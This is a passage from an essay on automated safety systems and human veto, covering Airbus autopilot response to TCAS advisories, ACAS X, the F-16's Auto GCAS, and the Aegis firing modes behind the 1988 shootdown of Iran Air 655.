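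The autopilot doesn't have to pull as hard as a pilot who starts late. EUROCONTROL gives three permitted combinations: a delay of up to three seconds with a pull of 0.15 g, four seconds with 0.20 g, or five seconds with 0.25 g. With 35 seconds to go and a required rate of 1,500 feet a minute, these would move a level aircraft by about 735, 725 and 710 feet.

To stop the manoeuvre, the crew disconnects the autopilot. The pilot can then follow the guidance bars by hand, or switch them off too and return to the standard procedure. Disconnecting does not reverse the manoeuvre, so a pilot who wants to fly against the advisory has to do so deliberately.

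With the autopilot engaged, this function flies the advisory if the crew does nothing. In 2002, the aircraft would have stayed on course. TCAS has therefore moved from level 4 to management by exception. This is close to a restricted-time veto, although there is no countdown and the pilot can still intervene after the manoeuvre begins. If the pilot is already flying by hand, the function only provides guidance, and the aircraft still stays on course unless the pilot acts.

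The crew have little time to judge the advisory before the autopilot acts on it. Above 20,000 feet the function typically arms about 13 seconds before the resolution advisory, but the crew don't yet know whether it will be a climb or a descent, or whether it will come at all. Once they know, they have at most five seconds before the manoeuvre starts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the function for the A380 in August 2009, according to a news item copied into *AirBus Auto Pilot Mod*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Airbus now installs it on every A350 and A380, and has included it on new A330s since April 2012 and on new A320-family aircraft since February 2017. Many older aircraft were still flying without it in September 2021, when it was switched on in only 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family, though many others needed only activation.

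There is little evidence on results. In trials at Toulouse, described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), the automatic response cut the delay to at most four seconds. Airbus also analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Long-haul aircraft receive one about every 1,050 flights, so this percentage is probably based on little more than a hundred advisories. It shows that crews accept the function, but gives little indication of how many collisions the function prevents. The other 9% were not necessarily refusals, since a pilot can disconnect the autopilot and still follow the advisory manually.

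### ACAS X and the uncertain pilot

TCAS II chooses an advisory by applying rules that engineers wrote by hand and that assume the standard five-second delay. ACAS X, the successor that the FAA has funded since 2009, uses a large table of numbers instead. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) wrote in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that one reason for the change was that the TCAS logic is hard to modify and does not easily accept new sources of tracking data.

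Engineers compute the table before the aircraft ever flies. They describe an encounter as a state, which includes the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each possible state a second later. The engineers also attach a cost to each bad outcome, with a very high cost for a collision and lower ones for an unnecessary alert or a reversal. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the closest approach, using the equation

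V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The actions include doing nothing. About once a second in flight, the computer estimates how likely each state is and uses the table to find the action with the lowest expected cost.

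The pilot's response is one of the uncertainties in the model. If a pilot who has not yet reacted has a one-in-six chance of doing so in each second, the average delay is still five seconds, as when the delay is assumed to be fixed. But 40% of pilots will not have reacted after five seconds and 16% will not have reacted after ten, and the optimisation has to allow for them.

An invented example shows how this changes the timing of an alert. Another aircraft is climbing towards ours, with an 80% chance of levelling off safely in the next few seconds. The penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. If pilots respond well, the chance of a collision when the other aircraft keeps climbing is 0.1% with an alert now and 0.2% with a later one. The expected penalty for alerting now is 10 + 0.2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 12 points. For waiting, it is only 0.2 × (10 + 0.002 × 10,000) = 6 points,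 because most of the time no alert is needed. If pilots often respond slowly or weakly, and the two risks rise to 0.2% and 1%, the expected penalty is 14 points for alerting now and 22 for waiting, so changing only the model of the pilot makes it better to alert now.

The result is therefore only as reliable as that model. Londner and Moss objected in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the pilot models used in simulations treat every encounter alike, which can lead to underestimates of the collision risk. The European radar data support their objection. By the lenient method, 24 of 38 aircraft in level flight showed no response eight seconds after an advisory to climb or descend, compared with 39 of 232 that were already climbing or descending. Although the numbers are small, the difference is large enough to take seriously.

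An autopilot with a known maximum delay would remove much of this uncertainty. However, the Airbus function was not yet available with ACAS X when EUROCONTROL published its guide in April 2025. ICAO's standards have allowed ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as an alternative to TCAS II since November 2022, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed it in European airspace from March 2025. In April, some ACAS Xa components still needed approval, and EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

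The versions for uncrewed aircraft allow more automatic action. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. Manufacturers can let the aircraft carry out these manoeuvres automatically, with an option for the remote pilot to override them. EUROCONTROL describes a wider "detect and avoid" arrangement where the drone manoeuvres by itself if the remote pilot does not respond to the alert.

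Automatic response is the normal setting in ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The drone is expected to start manoeuvring within one second, while the standard allows a human pilot five to ten seconds to respond to a first advisory. A remote pilot therefore has no realistic chance of vetoing the manoeuvre before it begins and can at best interrupt it. Neither version was approved for European airspace in April 2025.

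### Objections to automatic response

The most serious objection is that the autopilot will also obey a false advisory, a command to avoid a conflict that does not exist. EASA's *AD 2017-0196* (2017), a mandatory safety order, lists false advisories reported since 2012, mostly on the A320 family. The US Department of Transportation has published a similar order requiring operators to change the TCAS software or replace the computer.

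But the rules tell pilots to obey the same advisories by hand, and a pilot has little chance of recognising a false one in five seconds. The displays offer no independent check because they show what TCAS has calculated. Automatic response therefore adds less risk here than it first appears to. It does remove the accidental protection of a pilot being slow to follow a false advisory, but that slowness also delays the response to a real one.

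The veto is more useful against faults in the coupling itself. According to EASA's *AD 2014-0050R1* (2014), simulator sessions showed that an A330's autopilot could command an excessive vertical speed if the crew switched from one autopilot to the other during the manoeuvre. The green band shows the pilot what the aircraft should be doing, so a pilot who sees the aircraft overshoot the band has a good reason to disconnect the autopilot, even without knowing anything about the other aircraft.

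An unexpected manoeuvre could also startle the crew. Airbus responds that the function arms visibly at the traffic advisory, which gives them time to prepare. I find this only partly convincing, because short- and medium-haul crews receive about 215 traffic advisories for every resolution advisory and may come to expect that nothing will follow. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, which take one aircraft up through the other's altitude. Pilots may be more willing to intervene when the autopilot seems to be steering them towards the danger.

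Pilots could also lose the skill of flying advisories by hand. They already get very little practice, because short- and medium-haul aircraft receive a resolution advisory only about once in 3,000 flights. A pilot who makes 600 flights a year can expect one every five years. Airbus wants crews to train with and without the function, and points to training programmes that recommend practising TCAS procedures at least once every three years. Pritchett and Fleming found that their training programme worked, which suggests that simulators can supply the missing practice.

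IFALPA, the pilots' federation, asked in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* for a system that works through the flight director, so that pilots can either let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre or fly it by hand with the same guidance. The Airbus function does this. Pilots fly climb and descend advisories so badly today that there is a strong case for making automatic response the default, provided that crews keep practising the manual procedure.

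### Why a mistaken climb is usually tolerable

A default action can be wrong fairly often and still be a good choice if its mistakes do little harm. EUROCONTROL expects most advisories that take an aircraft off its cleared path to move it no more than a few hundred feet. Climb advisories in the radar study lasted 13 seconds on average. A level aircraft that responded exactly as the standard assumes would have climbed about 160 feet in that time, and about 460 feet after 25 seconds. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a mistaken climb usually leaves some room below the next aircraft.

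A mistaken maneuver is also easy to undo, because the autopilot returns to the selected altitude when the advisory ends. If a climb brings the aircraft too close to a third one, TCAS can account for both other aircraft. TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a mistaken descent could be fatal. Near an aircraft's maximum altitude, a climb could bring it close to a stall, and pilots must respond to a stall warning before the advisory.

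Unnecessary manoeuvres still disrupt controllers' plans and can set off further advisories. Almost two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off, typically because an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude fast with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond. Airbus has a second function, TCAS Alert Prevention, that automatically reduces vertical speed at the traffic advisory, which prevents the resolution advisory in many of these cases.

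## Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Unlike an airline pilot who responds badly to a collision advisory, a fighter pilot about to hit the ground may be unconscious. A hard turn can press the pilot into the seat with eight times the force of gravity (8 g), which drains blood from the brain. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), pilots who pass out this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover. In 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, passed out in a descending half-loop. US Air Force investigators found that the pilot was incapacitated for about five seconds and began moving the controls again about one second before the fatal impact.

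Other pilots are awake but don't realise they are descending. In cloud, the inner ear can get used to a gradual bank until the pilot no longer notices it, as a former flight surgeon explains in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Pilots also become absorbed in a task. The retired F-16 pilot Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, recalls a captain from the same base who dived at a target on a night gunnery run in 2009 and did not pull up in time.

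The Air Force calls all of these accidents controlled flight into terrain, because nothing is wrong with the aircraft. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report that these accidents accounted for a quarter of all the fighters the Air Force had lost in forty years. The accidents killed more of its fighter pilots than anything else.

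The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, but at that point many pilots are diving on purpose and about to pull up, so they learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off. Pilots who were in danger often missed them, and an unconscious pilot could not respond. Extra training did not help either. Griffin and colleagues report that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the accident rate.

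### From terrain map to recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground without the pilot's input. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it, and it entered service on the F-16 in late 2014.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position on that map. The computer then keeps repeating the same calculation, which Griffin and colleagues describe in four parts:

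1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery at that moment.
2. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft. The fan bends into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The computer divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a side view of the ground.
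3. It lays the predicted path over this side view. If the two touch anywhere, it requests a recovery, or "fly-up".
4. The autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and returns control to the pilot.

The comparison uses the recovery path instead of the path the aircraft is currently on. This lets the system wait until a recovery is about to become impossible, however high or low that happens to be. For a dive at speed *v* and angle γ, a steady pull of *n* g costs roughly this much height:

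height lost ≈ *v*² (1 − cos γ) ÷ [*g* (*n* − 1)]

A jet pulling up at 5 g loses about 70 feet of altitude in a 10-degree dive at 450 knots, and about 4,000 feet in a 55-degree dive at 652 knots. A system that always acted at the same height would be too late for the steep dive or much too early for the shallow one. The F-22 still has a simpler version with a fixed floor, which the pilot sets before relying on it.

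### An unconscious student over Arizona

The steeper of those two dives happened in May 2016, when an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 student was practising dogfighting with an instructor. The student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g at full afterburner. Jaros quotes a report that gives the heights and speeds.

| Time since the student passed out | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 17,000 feet | Not given | The nose begins to drop. |
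| About 22 seconds | 12,320 feet | 587 knots | The instructor calls "2 recover!" |
| About 24 seconds | 10,800 feet | 613 knots | The instructor calls again. The nose is 55 degrees below the horizon. |
| Just under 26 seconds | 8,760 feet | 652 knots | The instructor calls a third time, and Auto GCAS begins the recovery. |

Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, that the jet descended to under 4,400 feet. That is consistent with the table if the recovery bottomed out at about 4,400 feet. The formula accounts for 4,000 of the 4,360 feet lost. The aircraft was falling at about 900 feet a second, so it would have lost the other 360 feet in under half a second while the roll and pull took effect.

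Three spoken warnings in four seconds, from someone who could see exactly what was wrong, made no difference to the student. The instructor did not know whether the student or the machine had pulled out of the dive until they watched the cockpit recording. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, both contributed, because the student regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder.

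### Why the system waits so long

To choose when Auto GCAS should act, the engineers had pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns said that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. But in a steep dive, an aircraft that close to impact is too low to recover, since it might have 1,350 feet left and need 4,000. Burns probably meant 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could begin. The engineers set Auto GCAS to act when the pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react.

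By the time the jet pulls up by itself, an alert pilot has almost always pulled up already, so the system seldom acts against the pilot's wishes. The pilot's inaction is also easier to interpret than it is in a Cirrus, where someone who doesn't answer "Are you alert?" may just be busy. A fighter pilot who hasn't reacted half a second before a crash becomes unavoidable may have fainted, lost track of the horizon or fixated on a target, but needs the same manoeuvre in each case.

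A veto window before the manoeuvre would defeat the purpose, because an unconscious pilot could not use it and a disoriented pilot, convinced that the aircraft was level, might use it to cancel the recovery. To give an alert pilot five seconds to decide, the system would also have to alert the pilot five seconds earlier. In the Arizona dive, that would have been at about 13,000 feet, before the instructor's first call. Pilots on ordinary attack runs would then have to veto the manoeuvre repeatedly, and that habit would be as dangerous as the old habit of ignoring warnings.

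The 1998 test version warned the pilot before a fly-up. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by an Aviation Week writer who flew in the jet's back seat, describes two arrowheads that appeared on the pilot's display about five seconds beforehand and moved together until their points touched. They prompted the pilot to pull up, which would make the fly-up unnecessary. If the pilot did not, the autopilot pulled up without requiring a response. The test pilot removed the arrowheads from the display for a run at 200 feet to avoid distraction.

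The late trigger also reflects the order of the system's requirements, which Griffin and colleagues list from highest priority to lowest as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Shapiro explains that under the first, the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the aircraft's or the pilot's limits, or endanger either. Under the second, it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation. If preventing a crash might break either of these requirements, the system goes inactive, so it no longer acts by default.

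Preventing collisions is the system's only purpose, but it comes last in the design priorities because pilots had switched off earlier systems that got in their way, which left them without protection.

### What the pilot can still do

Once a fly-up begins, the pilot can add to it or stop it. In the first save, in November 2014, a pilot in a steep gunnery dive pulled 7 g when the system took over. Air Force Magazine says the aircraft bottomed out about 1,300 feet higher than it would have on the autopilot alone.

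Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the developers originally let them override any part of the manoeuvre. The developers changed their minds after flight tests. Mark Skoog, who directed the tests for the Air Force, said that the aircraft had lost hundreds of feet because of an override of only 0.3 seconds. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a fly-up, but still let the pilot pull up harder. To stop the manoeuvre altogether, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

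This is management by exception, but the pilot has almost no time to intervene. The pilot can still veto the recovery completely, but only through a deliberate action that a slumping or startled pilot is unlikely to perform by accident. The designers removed the partial veto because a small correction in the wrong direction could turn a successful recovery into a crash.

### Counting the saves

In the newest count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il reported the figures in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language news item on Israel's decision to install the system in its F-16s. Lockheed Martin's website has the same totals. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of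 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

The laboratory's page may be older. Lockheed Martin's number may also be out of date, because in 2022 the Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s, and "at least" allows for a higher count.

The Air Force also counted three F-22s as saved, but Lockheed Martin accepted only one. According to Popular Science, a disoriented F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016 heard the system's alert at 1,540 feet and recovered without help from the autopilot. The Air Force Safety Center called this a save because the pilot would otherwise probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. Lockheed Martin followed a Pentagon safety office that had reviewed the same three incidents and confirmed only one. The fixed floor makes saves harder to confirm, because dropping below a set altitude is weaker evidence of a coming crash than a recovery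 path that touches a mountain.

Counting saves requires judging whether the pilot would have crashed without the system. The Arizona student almost certainly would have, but it would be harder to tell for a pilot who was already starting to pull up when the system acted. Still, the F-16 total has already passed the ten lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the fleet's remaining service.

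### Nuisance activations and blind spots

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention when the pilot already had the situation under control. One test pilot told Jaros that the 422nd, a test squadron, had three of them in 1,000 flight hours. Another pilot mentioned unnecessary fly-ups caused by formation flying and steep manoeuvres, and said they were easy to cancel with the paddle switch.

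Strafing drew the most complaints. The pilot dives at a ground target to fire the gun and has to hold the dive until close range. According to Jaros's test pilot, a run at the recommended speed and angle does not trigger a fly-up. A slow, shallow run can, because the jet is near the ground and less able to pull up. A steep run above about 500 knots can also trigger one. Rising ground beyond the target caused one fly-up in the squadron's tests. Some of these pilots may have been flying more dangerously than they thought, but a fly-up still ruins their attack.

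Even though the system triggers so late, it probably interrupts many more alert pilots than endangered ones. If 600 F-16s each flew 300 hours a year, they would have logged 1.44 million hours in the eight years to 2022, or 120,000 for each of the 12 saves. At the test squadron's rate, that means about 360 nuisance activations per save. This estimate is rough, and the true ratio could be very different, since test pilots fly unusual profiles and not every F-16 had the system from the start. Saving a pilot's life is still worth many interruptions, since each one usually just wastes a few seconds and spoils a gunnery run.

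The system cannot prevent every crash. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) points out that it cannot move the throttle, so it may be unable to recover an aircraft that needs less power. An aircraft that is too slow to climb needs more power, but the 1998 version could only call out "Power! Power!" That version also went into standby when the pilot opened the refuelling door, selected alternate flaps or lowered the landing gear, so it gave no protection on the approach to landing. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but Griffin and colleagues limit their similar claim to accidents with the landing gear up.

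Auto GCAS also depends on data about the aircraft's position. Its monitoring software checks that the system's components are working and blocks the manoeuvre if it would be unsafe, as "do no harm" requires. A navigation failure can therefore remove the protection while also making the pilot more likely to become disoriented.

Two F-16 accidents show how that combination can arise. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a night flight in Michigan in December 2020. The pilot lost satellite data shortly after take-off, tried to realign the navigation system in flight, and died in the crash. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that another F-16 crashed near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023 after its combined satellite and inertial navigation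 unit failed in bad weather. These accidents, like the Thunderbird crash of 2018, are evidence against Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had it and it was on.

### Thirty years to reach the cockpit

Work on automatic recovery began in the mid-1980s. The 1998 tests with Sweden showed that it worked, but the hardware changes the F-16 needed cost too much, and the programme stalled. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis that had counted against the programme and found that it listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. Once Mapes added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots being incapacitated or reacting too late, not from combat or mechanical failure.

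By then the Air Force had upgraded its newer F-16s for other reasons, so they needed only new software. The development team made 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and finished in 2010. The system took another four years to reach squadrons. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, just as the first squadrons were receiving it. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to change, so they needed extra hardware and received the system later.

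The rollout was faster on the F-35. Lockheed Martin originally planned to deliver Auto GCAS for it in about 2026, but installation began in 2019 (Lockheed Martin, 2019). By 2022 nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As had it, compared with about two-thirds of its F-16s. Asia Times reported no F-35A saves as of mid-2020.

The US Navy has been slower to adopt Auto GCAS. According to Defense Daily, the Navy's programme manager for the F/A-18 Super Hornet said that installing the system would not be difficult, but that tests could be expensive because "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". In a law for fiscal 2019, Congress told the Navy to look for ways to make the aircraft safer. Aviation Week found that the Navy had done little about this by 2025, although it had written in its own budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades.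 The Navy now plans to install the system on Super Hornets and their electronic-warfare version, the Growler.

Older Hornets are getting a similar system first. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights. The Navy used 16 of them to check that the system would not interfere when it shouldn't. Like the F-16's version, it does not control the throttle.

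### When the machine's judgement is open to dispute

No pilot wants to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to. It can calculate this from a map and the laws of motion, usually better than the pilot can at that moment. If it is wrong, the pilot gets the aircraft back within seconds. Not every urgent decision meets these conditions, so Auto GCAS doesn't prove that people should let machines act first whenever time is short.

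Waiting until the last second works in the fighter because almost every pilot who understands the situation has already pulled up by then. Suppose instead that a machine has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. An operator who has done nothing by the last second may be distracted or may have concluded that the aircraft is harmless. Waiting longer doesn't show which, because a competent operator with good reasons for holding fire will still be holding fire at the end.

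Designers of other systems could copy part of this design by having the machine act at the last useful moment, wherever delay does not itself make the action less likely to work. This leaves people the most time to act on their own judgement, but as with any veto window, the extra time helps only if the operator can learn something new during it.

Even in a fighter, the pilot's aims can conflict with the system's purpose. A pilot who is strafing wants to avoid the ground but also wants to hit a target, and may accept a smaller margin to do so. Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move. The developers gave their system for avoiding mid-air collisions nine escape manoeuvres instead of one, and each aircraft has to coordinate its choice with the other. Hostile aircraft will not coordinate, and there is no map of their intentions as there is of the terrain. The operator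 also cannot take back control a few seconds after a mistaken missile launch, as a pilot can after an automatic pull-up.

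## Aegis firing modes and the shootdown of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes had a few minutes to judge whether an aircraft approaching over the Strait of Hormuz was hostile. They mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. Aegis can fire without anyone's approval if the crew sets it to do so, but that morning several people had to press buttons or turn a key before the ship could launch a missile. The case therefore counts against the view that a weapon is safe enough if a person has to approve each shot.

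### From radar track to missile

The Navy built Aegis because its older ships could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving at almost the same time. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalls the fear that Soviet ships and bombers would attack a carrier group this way.

NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, divides the process of engaging a target into four steps. The radar detects an object. Computers merge the data from different sensors into a track, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. Operators choose a weapon, and the computers calculate when to fire and where the missile will meet the target. The ship launches the missile. On the Vincennes, a separate radar lit up the target so the missile could home in on the reflection. According to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the main radar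 can follow more than 100 targets.

Aegis relies on an operator, or on a rule the crew has loaded in advance, to identify the object it is tracking. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

### Doctrine statements and firing modes

The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that they define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The official investigation, Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, lists several that were active on the Vincennes:

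- Send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query once a minute to every track more than 5 miles away. (Miles here are nautical.)
- Alert the operator to inbound aircraft 45 to 55 miles away, and again at 15 to 30 miles.
- Label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it is at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

Flight 655 never met the last rule, since it flew at under 400 knots and below 14,000 feet. An operator marked it "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, because a standing order of the US task force in the Gulf required crews to give that label to every track that originated in Iran. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, later had that order corrected.

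Doctrine statements can also govern firing. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings.

| Setting | What happens | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operators carry out the engagement step by step | No launch |
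| Semi-Auto | Aegis prepares part of the engagement, and a person fires | No launch |
| Auto SM | Aegis prepares more of it, and a person still fires | No launch |
| Auto-Special | Aegis fires at any track that matches the loaded doctrine | The missile launches |

Only Auto-Special is management by exception; the other three modes are management by consent, even though two of them have "auto" in their names. A crew also has to enable automatic fire beforehand. A naval training slide from the 1990s, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, leaves automatic engagement to "command discretion" and notes that operators must take further steps before any weapon can fire.

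Scharre describes the Aegis of the 2010s. The Vincennes had an early version, which may not have had the same four settings. The training text calls Aegis the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction, so automatic firing was not a later addition. Later additions include the SPY-6 radar and Baseline 9, a version that combines defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles and is covered in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*.

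Automatic fire is for attacks that leave no time for human approval. A radar 15 metres above the sea first detects a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves at about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 84 seconds later, and at 700 metres a second, 36 seconds later. The defending missile needs part of that time to reach the attacker. The crew of the Vincennes had more time with Flight 655, which they tracked for more than seven minutes.

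The Vincennes had one weapon in an automatic mode that morning, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles at close range. The crew had switched on its "hold fire" setting, so they had in effect vetoed any automatic firing in advance.

### The morning of 3 July

The Vincennes had been in the region since May, helping to protect merchant ships during the Iran-Iraq War. At about 06:15 (all times are UTC, three and a half hours behind Iranian time), Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43. During the fight, the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

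Flight 655 took off four minutes later from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Airbus A300 was on a short scheduled flight to Dubai, 27 minutes late. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway but flew three or four miles from the centre line. The control tower did not warn the pilots about the fighting ahead.

Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and testimony.

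| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner. |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first warning, on a military frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's two main guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The commander agrees but wants a warning first. |
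| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire. |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | The frigate USS Sides sends the last warning on the civilian distress frequency. Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles | 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship. |
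| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

### A military code from the airfield

IFF equipment sends a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied on Mode III with the code 6760 throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded no other code for it. But the operator in charge of identification was also sending queries by hand from a separate control unit. The unit showed a Mode II reply of 1100, a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

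The unit accepts replies only from a limited area around the track the operator selects, and in 1988 this area did not move when the track did. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown on, but the unit was still picking up replies from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

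The report of an F-14 went out over the internal voice circuits, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the command team, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the track kept its F-14 label. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

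Six airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous week and F-4 fighters about two a day in early June. Based on these numbers alone, an aircraft taking off was more likely to be an airliner, which might have made the crew hesitate. The crew's own experience suggested the opposite, because US ships had issued 150 challenges in the month before, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Iranian fighters had also taken off during the last sea battle there, in April.

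### How the captain's time went

Fogarty estimated that Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. Crist estimated four minutes, but thought that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

Rogers spent most of this time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to let the other one fire. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew directed the fighting. Rogers had set the large screen to show the boats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

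Those reports came mainly from an experienced officer in the next seat. Rogers had put this officer in charge of the air picture for Gulf operations, which left the usual air-defence post to someone less experienced. The experienced officer also had to keep headquarters informed by radio, and Fogarty found that this made it harder to assess the aircraft independently. Crist described Rogers's style as "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander overrules them. This is a human form of management by exception, and it made Rogers more dependent on what the officer reported.

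The plan was to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers let the aircraft come closer because there were no signs of a fighter's radar. At the aircraft's recorded speed, this added about 80 seconds, during which Rogers listened to reports that were wrong. If someone had read out the altitude from a console in that time, the airliner might have been saved.

### The descent that never happened

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was losing altitude. A descending fighter could be starting an attack, while an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would be climbing. The data tapes show that Flight 655 climbed until the missile hit it, and the crew of the Sides also saw it climbing.

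Crist found that the coordinator had repeated the reports in every gap on the circuit and ended up shouting. The officer beside Rogers passed them on without looking at the console directly in front, which showed the correct altitude. The officer later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". In this case, automation bias would have led the officer to the right answer. Fogarty concluded that the ship might not have fired if Rogers had relied only on the information from Aegis.

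Nobody has fully explained the false reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have mixed up altitude and range, or read out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes. Several of the crew also misremembered the altitude around the time of the launch as 7,800 feet, which was the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

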